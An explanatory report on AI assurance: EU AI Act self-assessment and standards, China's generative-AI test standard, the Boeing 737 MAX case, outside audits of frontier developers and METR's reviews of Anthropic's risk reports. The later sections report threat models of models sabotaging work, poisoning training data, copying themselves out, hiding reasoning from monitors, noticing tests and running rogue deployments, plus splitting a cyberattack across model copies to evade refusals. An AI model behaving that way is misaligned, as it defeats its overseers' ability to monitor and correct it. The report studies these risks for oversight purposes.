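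The provider must repeat the whole procedure after a substantial modification, which the act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Selling the hiring tool to universities to rank student applications would count, because admissions is a different purpose. Replacing the scoring model probably would too.

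But the vendor doesn't have to repeat the assessment for changes it defined and documented in advance, according to VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also tests and certifies products. For example, the original file might allow the vendor to retrain the tool every month on new applications, as long as each new version keeps all the shortlisting ratios above 0.8 and loses no more than two percentage points of accuracy. This is sensible for software that changes often, but the vendor both sets the limits and decides whether an update stays within them.

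An employer that substantially modifies the tool takes on the vendor's duties for the new version. The vendor must then give the employer the documentation, information about the tool's known limitations and enough technical access to test it.

A vendor that lawfully sells its tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without any assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. (Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.) Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and then put off redesigns, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

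### What counts as "appropriate" accuracy?

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. One vendor's assessor might accept a tool that agrees with recruiters 70% of the time, while another's might insist on 90%, and neither would clearly be wrong. Accountants would call such a vague criterion unsuitable.

A technical standard can narrow the disagreement. Suppose a standard required vendors to choose an error measure and a target before testing, test at least 1,000 applications from each sector in which they sell the tool, report the results by sex and age, and explain any group's error rate that is more than a quarter above the average. An assessor could check each step from the records, but the vendor would still choose the target, so the standard wouldn't settle how accurate the tool has to be. A standard could also set the target itself, but it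 would be hard to find one figure that suits both a tool for ranking nurses and a tool for scoring loans.

A harmonised standard also shifts the burden of proof. The law presumes that a tool following one complies, so the authorities have to show otherwise. A vendor that follows no such standard has to show that its tool complies.

### Who writes the standards, and which ones exist

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards, and their members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting the standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. The committee sends each draft to the national members for an "enquiry", in which they vote and comment, and normally for a formal vote after that. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews the published standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the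 law, has it cited in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity takes effect with that citation.

The standards are late, and the European Union gave this as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed the committee to skip the formal vote when the enquiry result is positive, as an "exceptional and temporary measure". Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first version of a standard could contain mistakes that reviewers had already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the accelerated process, which also moved some drafting to a smaller group, could undermine consensus.

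By late 2026, the committee had finished one important standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and calls it a harmonised standard in force from 14 October. But a standard can be adopted without being cited in the Official Journal, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page from June, labelled it "Not Harmonized". A vendor that wants the presumption of conformity should check the Official Journal for the citation.

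EN 18286 would help the vendor with only the first of Annex VI's checks, on company procedures. It won't specify how accurate the tool should be. The committee circulated a draft on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for enquiry in May. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists that draft and the first part of a "trustworthiness framework" as still in development. It lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in progress, but the published ones include a standard on the competence of AI ethicists and a report on environmental sustainability, neither of which is much use for a conformity assessment.

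A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission was not doing enough to make the standard-setting process transparent and inclusive. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but she suggested ways to open up the procedures. The committee decides what "appropriate" means for job applicants across Europe, but, as the Ombudsman recorded, the Commission had told the complainant earlier in the case that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among those taking part.

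Until the remaining standards arrive, the vendor has to interpret the act's wording for itself. It can work from the published drafts, borrow from international standards and follow any guidance from the Commission, which may also issue "common specifications" to fill a gap. The vendor must describe its solutions in the technical documentation in enough detail for an authority to judge them. A careful vendor can do this well, but two vendors with the same CE mark may have run very different tests.

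### A standard with pass marks

China has taken the opposite approach for generative AI. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must file them with the government and submit a safety assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, explained how to carry out this assessment in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned these requirements into a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

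Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the rest concern commercial wrongs and individual rights, including privacy and copyright, and the last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The company first writes its own question banks. The main one needs at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. A second needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. A third needs at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health, so that a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The company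 should update all the banks monthly. It then takes random samples from them. The pass marks in the 2025 standard are as follows.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Where the pass mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | Reference appendix |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | Reference appendix |
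| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | Main text |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Reference appendix |

The pass marks are much less open to interpretation than the word "appropriate". A model that gives 101 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions fails, although people may still disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable.

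The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample rather than to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on ethnic discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and got everything else right would score 97.5% and pass. The company also writes the questions, and the standard controls their number and subjects but not their difficulty. The pass marks may also be lenient, since a model that just passes gives an unacceptable answer to one in ten test questions.

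A numerical test can still miss the most important dangers. In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The measurable part of the standard is about content, much of it political content that the Chinese government wants to suppress.

Under China's 2024 document, a company may assess itself or hire an outside agency, and it must record, with evidence, whether the service conforms to each provision. The signature rules are stricter than the EU's. An in-house report needs at least three signatures: those of the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal assessment. An EU declaration of conformity needs only one. The Chinese authorities also receive the report as part of the filing, while European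 authorities see the vendor's file only if they ask for it.

The Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard is less firm than its table of numbers suggests. The label "GB/T" denotes a recommended standard, and the testing methods are now in an appendix marked "for reference". In an editorial note, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are given the intense competition and rapid model releases among Chinese companies. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to pass the standard, were among its drafters.

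### Why let companies assess themselves?

The best argument for self-assessment is that the company knows its system better than anyone else. The vendor's engineers know which data they left out, which shortcuts they took before a deadline and which employers have complained. They can run a bias test on every monthly version, whereas an outside auditor might visit once a year. If they find a problem in March, they can fix it before the April release, while it is still easy to fix and has not affected anyone. And because the law requires a file, a regulator who later investigates has a dated record of what the vendor knew.

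Self-assessment is also quicker to introduce, because it doesn't have to wait for a profession of qualified AI auditors. This was part of the EU's reasoning. The act's preamble cites the current experience of product-safety certifiers as one reason to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

However, companies do not always know their own systems well. Many vendors now build their tools on another company's language model and know no more than an outside auditor about what went into it. The AI Act requires a written agreement under which the model's supplier provides the information and technical access the vendor needs, but a small vendor may struggle to get much from a very large supplier.

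The more familiar problem is motive, since the vendor picks the measure, sets the threshold, runs the test and signs the result, and it loses sales if the system fails. This can distort the result even if nobody lies. An engineer who gets a ratio of 0.78 can try a different sample of employers, get 0.81 and honestly believe that the second sample was more representative. If the file contains only the second test, a reader can't know about the first.

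### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a well-documented case of this problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't check every part of a new aircraft itself. Under a programme Congress mandated, it delegates some of the work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained, and their employees do it on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*.

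Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. In preliminary findings reported by Good Morning America, the House committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, and had played down the fact that it was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing's own classification therefore influenced how closely the FAA examined the system.

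The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) announced a report that blamed the fatal 737 Max crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the system, but the company never fixed the problems. The FAA had found that the aircraft complied with existing standards, yet the investigators called it "demonstratively unsafe".

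In a 2016 internal survey cited by the House Transportation Committee (2020), 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did the checking on the FAA's behalf said they had felt "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest. The committee also quoted a Boeing employee's 2015 email, which described FAA officials at a presentation on the aircraft as "like dogs watching T.V." If the officials couldn't follow the presentation, they couldn't do much to check what Boeing told them.

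These findings come from a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes an expert review that instead found the certification process effective. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, took this as proof that the process didn't need rebuilding. The two views are partly compatible, because delegation could work well for most aircraft and still fail when a manufacturer has a commercial reason to describe a new and dangerous feature as minor.

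The AI Act has a similar weak point, because a provider whose system falls under one of the listed uses can decide that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and so avoid the high-risk rules. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, but the European Union has simplified the registration, and authorities see the reasoning only on request. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption, so a tool that ranks applicants should not qualify, but a vendor could still be tempted to describe its product as software that merely "organises" CVs. No regulator will be involved before the vendor sells the tool, whereas Boeing had one involved before its aircraft flew.

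### Can the threat of punishment keep companies honest?

Defenders of self-assessment reply that a company knows it may be held responsible for the declaration it signs. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can demand the company's documentation, order corrections or take the tool off the market. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through those authorities. People harmed by a tool can sue. If a false declaration is likely to cost more than an honest assessment, even a company that cares only about money will assess itself honestly, and the public will not have to pay for thousands of outside audits.

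The reasoning is sound if the penalty and the chance of detection are high enough. Suppose that proper bias testing and the resulting redesign would cost the vendor €200,000. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, while for larger companies it is the higher. A vendor with a turnover of €40 million would therefore risk at most €1.2 million. Looking only at the fine, cheating would be cheaper unless the chance of getting caught was above one in six. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a chance of one in 1,500 would be enough to remove the financial advantage of cheating. In practice fines are often below the maximum, so the chances would need to be higher.

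One in six is a demanding target for a new regulator, and the European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that member states had been late in setting up their authorities. Enforcement may be stronger for the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, which are those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms. The Office's officials may enter business premises, copy records, order access to a company's system, and appoint outside auditors to help. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. The hiring-tool vendor would come under the AI Office if its tool were part of a very large job-search platform, and otherwise usually under a national authority.

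Detection also depends on someone noticing the harm. An aircraft crash is obvious, but a woman whom the hiring tool ranks 40th instead of 12th gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants and cannot see anyone else's score. Monitoring data on thousands of applicants might show the pattern, but the vendor holds those data.

Lawsuits have similar limits. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not a lost chance at a job. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law and would need enough evidence to start a case.

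Even heavy liability doesn't always prevent disasters. Boeing had clear reasons to avoid one. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the 737 MAX crashes cost it far more in grounded aircraft and lost orders. Managers under pressure to meet a deadline may not believe that a disaster will happen.

Punishment is weakest as a deterrent for the harms that frontier developers might cause. A developer whose model contributed to $1 trillion of damage could not pay for it, so the company's own loss would stop at bankruptcy. It would have reason to spend less on prevention than the damage would justify, and a regulator that investigated afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

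## How does an outside audit work, and what does its level of access decide?

An outside auditor can look for problems before they cause harm, but can only draw conclusions from what the developer lets it see. Suppose that the frontier developer from the earlier sections has just released version 5.0 of its model. Its framework requires nine tests before any release, and extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of skills useful for making biological weapons. The developer hires an audit firm to report on the release. (The firm, its findings and the figures in this example are fictional.)

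### Terms and scope

An outside audit begins with a contract that sets what the auditor may see, for how long, and what it may publish. Developers have mostly negotiated these contracts one at a time and in confidence, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want standard terms so that a developer can't seek out the most accommodating auditor. Under AEF-1, an existing standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators disclose who they are, what they examined, how much access they had, and what publication restrictions they accepted, and their fee may not depend on the result.

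Publication terms affect how much an outsider can conclude from a report. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but any of them could have withdrawn without an announcement before agreeing to the use of its confidential information. So a reader can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

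No auditor could answer the question "Is this release safe?", so the auditor and the developer replace it with claims that evidence could contradict:

- The developer ran all nine tests on version 5.0 before releasing it.
- The model scores below 50% on the biology test, even when the tester works hard to get a high score.
- The public product has the safeguards that the framework describes.
- Only a named group of staff can copy the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

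Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which tests it will run and what would count against each claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step, called pre-registration, but also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

The developer's choice of scope can leave a serious risk unexamined. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that the company gave third parties a near-final version to examine for several other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no comparable outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. A company may also commission no review at all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of its August 2026 risk report but had not, according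 to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

### Gathering the evidence

The auditor begins with the developer's controls, the procedures meant to stop the release of a risky model. It asks for a log of the past year's releases, chooses twelve itself, and compares the date of each test result with the date a manager approved the release. It also checks that customers received the same version that the engineers tested. Suppose the manager approved version 4.2 on 3 March and the last test result arrived on 5 March. The model passed that test, but the developer broke its own rule, and the auditor has to find out whether this was a one-time mistake or a regular practice.

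A control can also seem sound in theory and fail under attack, so an auditor may try to defeat it. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Next, the auditor tests the model directly. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is how hard the tester works to draw out the model's full ability. The developer's engineers asked each biology question once and got a score of 41%. The auditor lets the model use a search engine, asks each question ten times and takes the most common answer, and the score rises to 55%. Both scores are accurate for how the test was run, but the second puts the model over the limit.

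For this test the auditor needs a version of the model without its safeguards. If the ordinary version refuses to answer, the auditor learns that the refusals work, but not what the model could do if someone got past them. The developer also has to promise not to keep the auditor's questions or train on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting marker text in the question set so that testers can check whether a model has learned from the questions.

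The auditor can't repeat all nine tests with this much care, so it waits until the developer has handed over every result, then picks two at random and reruns them with the developer's own settings. If the developer reported 41% and the rerun gives 43%, the difference is no cause for concern. If the rerun gives 60%, the auditor has reason to distrust the other seven results and repeat more of those tests. A developer that doesn't know which tests the auditor will rerun also has less reason to make any result look better than it is.

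Finally, the auditor interviews staff, because records contain only what somebody chose to write down. An engineer might mention that the team ran the biology test three times and filed the lowest score. For ordinary AI systems, Kim and colleagues wrote separate interview questions for each group involved, from leaders and developers to the people the system affects, and drew up a grid for comparing an organisation's work with best practice at each stage. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a developer could otherwise put forward only people with nothing awkward to report.

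### From the draft to the public report

The developer sees a draft so that it can correct mistakes. For example, the auditor might have listed a test as missing when the framework requires it only for larger models. The auditor fixes such errors but doesn't soften a conclusion just because the developer dislikes it. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor record every objection and the response to it, and send disputes the two sides can't settle to arbitration. In its exercise with four companies, METR sent out a draft a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments.

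The lead auditor then signs a conclusion. For this release it might read: "In our opinion, the developer ran all nine required tests on version 5.0 before release. In one of the twelve releases we sampled, it approved the release before the last result came in. Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the public product lacks the safeguards described in the framework. We do not agree that the model scores below 50% on the biology test." The developer would then have to add the extra safeguards required under its framework. The signature itself has some value. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

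State law will dictate part of the report's contents for some developers, but the process after signing is much the same everywhere. The board and senior executives get the full text, and the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. The auditor should comment on the cuts because readers can't judge the missing material themselves. METR asks how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons are true, whether the cuts fairly balance the company's interests with the public's, and whether any of them bears on a point where METR disagrees with the company.

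The conclusion should also state when it lapses. This one might cover version 5.0 with its present filters and tools, and expire after six months or as soon as the developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this "live certification", and concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Some conditions lie outside the developer's control. Anthropic listed the assumptions behind its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR proposed adding the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because that developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

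### What each kind of access can rule out

With black-box access, the auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. A bad result is strong evidence, because a model that writes a working cyberattack during a test is capable of writing one. A good result is much weaker evidence, since it rules out only dangers that appear under ordinary testing.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With white-box access, the auditor can work directly on the model's weights and on its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. The auditor can then use the model's own mathematics to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, study its internal workings, or train it further. Further training, called fine-tuning, makes a negative result more convincing. If the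 auditor trains the model on several hundred solved virology problems and it still fails the biology test, lack of ability becomes a more plausible explanation than poor prompting. Even so, the result rules out only abilities that this amount of training would have brought out.

Grey-box access covers everything between these two, though definitions vary. The auditor might get a version of the model without safeguards, the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). In the biology test, the chain of thought can show that the model misread the question, which suggests that its score understates its ability. Developers often show customers only a summary of this reasoning, but in METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all four companies provided the raw chains of thought of their most capable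 internal models.

None of this would help the auditor check the release rule, because a complete copy of the weights contains no record of when the engineers ran a test or whether they discarded a bad result. The auditor also needs access to documents and people, which Casper and colleagues called "outside-the-box" access. Their definition included training methods, data, code and internal test results. They argued that an auditor who knows how a developer built a model can also design better tests for it.

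Much of the progress in outside audits since 2024 has come from access to internal records and staff. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not reached its own policy's threshold, at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from the report that Anthropic seemed to have already passed that threshold. In thezvi's view, someone who saw only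 the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

### Companies' objections to deep access

A developer has good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access to its systems. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and every extra person with access is another target for thieves. Training methods are also very valuable to rivals. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep access, acknowledge that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

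The objection is strongest for the weights, but engineers can partly answer it by running the auditor's tests where the weights are already stored. In a secure evaluation environment, the auditor submits tests and receives the results but can't copy the model, and the developer can't see the tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data even from the computer's owner. So far the trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

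Other safeguards come from industries that already share secrets with outsiders. In a company merger, "clean teams" study confidential files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could work on the developer's premises or on laptops that the developer monitors, and could face lawsuits and professional sanctions for a leak. A developer could also divide its secrets among several auditors, but the auditors would then be less likely to notice a risk that arises from two parts of the company together.

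In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level. At the bottom level, evaluators such as the biosafety non-profit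 SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

The public may see less than an auditor who has almost full access. METR's 11-week investigation was separate from this arrangement, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's published report. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. METR admitted readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

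The second reason deserves some weight, because a faster race would increase the danger METR was investigating. But it supports keeping the details from rivals, not from a government. A regulator could read the full text and check METR's reasoning without disclosing the details to rivals.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

A correctly done audit can still mislead people who take its conclusion about one part of a company as a conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

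**Portfolio blindness** occurs when the auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one. Our developer's version 5.0 might be well protected while its researchers use a stronger, unreleased model with no safeguards and permission to edit the company's code. The audit of version 5.0 would be accurate but would reveal very little about the company's biggest risk.

**Configuration drift** happens when the system around a model changes but the model stays the same. Suppose the auditor finds that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology questions. A month later, customers complain that it also blocks their homework questions, so an engineer loosens it and the figure falls to 80%. The model still has the same weights the auditor tested, so a reader who checks only the version number would think the auditor's conclusion still applied. Adding a tool, changing the model's standing instructions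 or sending some users to a different model can have the same effect.

Components that each pass their own tests can be dangerous in combination. For example, a model might refuse to plan a cyberattack in a single chat, but a user could write a program that splits the attack into twenty innocent-looking tasks, gives each one to a fresh copy of the model and assembles the answers. An auditor who tested one chat at a time would miss this danger.

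A **boundary mismatch** occurs when the auditor tests the security of one route to a model but misses a less protected one. The developer's public service might have excellent passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, while hundreds of employees can reach the servers that hold the weights. A thief who copies the weights from those servers bypasses all the protections the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, including its computing hardware. Training a model takes many chips, so an auditor who can account for the chips might discover a model that nobody mentioned. But a company-wide audit costs more and takes longer, and an auditor with a fixed budget would have to examine each part less closely. For a buyer who wants to know about one product, a narrow audit with a clearly stated scope may be the better choice.

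### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that shows how many of these errors an auditor has ruled out. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. The last column gives their view as of January 2026, when they published the proposal.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness |
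|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a little internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
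| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; extensive internal documents; interviews in several departments; some continuous monitoring | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release rule | Problems in anything outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
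| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | White-box access; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring tools or the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

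The levels measure how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The biggest step on the scale is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company isn't lying. The auditor looks for deliberate deception only at the two upper levels. AAL-4 is meant for uses such as checking an AI agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

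Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, although they accept that some other professions wouldn't call this level of work an audit. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 in the near term. Cost is a weak objection to AAL-2, since a company that just met the Illinois revenue threshold of $500 million would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because an AAL-2 engagement takes months and some developers release a new model every few weeks.

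### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

The most fully documented outside review of a frontier developer's safety claims began on 20 August 2025, when METR started reviewing a draft Anthropic report on "sabotage risk". This is the risk that Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It described the exercise as practice for obligations it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier AI framework. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October.

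Anthropic's argument covered nine ways in which a model could do such harm, including poisoning the training data of future models, planting hidden weaknesses in code and copying itself out of the company. It rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

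METR saw the unredacted draft, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its abilities on the relevant tests, and that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic answered all ten, but METR could not publish the answers.

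To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, so it relied largely on the company's word for both the answers and the estimates.

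The most valuable result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may leave out the reasoning a monitor needs to see. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

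METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine pathways. It "mostly" agreed with the second and third general claims. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. METR defined a significant issue as one that adds real uncertainty to a claim without changing the main conclusion.

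Two of the three significant issues concerned hidden behaviour. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to plan its deception without any visible reasoning, which it thought very unlikely. METR replied that training could make concealment a habit that needs no planning. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not realised it was being tested. METR's third objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, which might be easy if the company took no precautions against it.

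METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. That is a reasonable argument about one model, but it will not apply to stronger ones. Anthropic also chose the subject of the review. For instance, the review did not cover biological weapons because the report didn't.

Anthropic made only small cuts to the published report, and METR judged them reasonable. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had to submit its own text to Anthropic for review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes to it.

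Later reviews were more critical. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and again agreed the risk was very low. But it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and it thought a small staff survey was poor evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. METR (2026) added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

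In May 2026, METR found that a different Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had again used a staff survey as evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and repeated this objection in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Six months later, METR measured such a speed-up at Anthropic.

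### Which levels auditors have reached

Auditors were already working at AAL-1 when Brundage and colleagues published their scale. METR's 2025 review went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, with ten weeks of work and access to unredacted documents. It fell short of AAL-2 because it included only one interview and METR had to take several claims on trust.

METR's 2026 work comes closer to AAL-2. In its exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined each company's models and internal use of AI, combining its own tests with confidential information. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. The 11-week investigation at Anthropic had the length and the access to unreleased models' results that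 AAL-2 calls for, but covered only one question. Neither project was a complete AAL-2 audit, because METR did not set out to check whether a company had followed its release rules. An auditor could now do a complete one if the developer agreed.

The estimated date for AAL-3 has not yet arrived. One evaluator, METR, has had continuing access to Anthropic's systems and staff since October. That access is an important part of AAL-3, which also requires several accredited auditors over a period of years, with the authority to examine any decision and a way to account for the company's computing.

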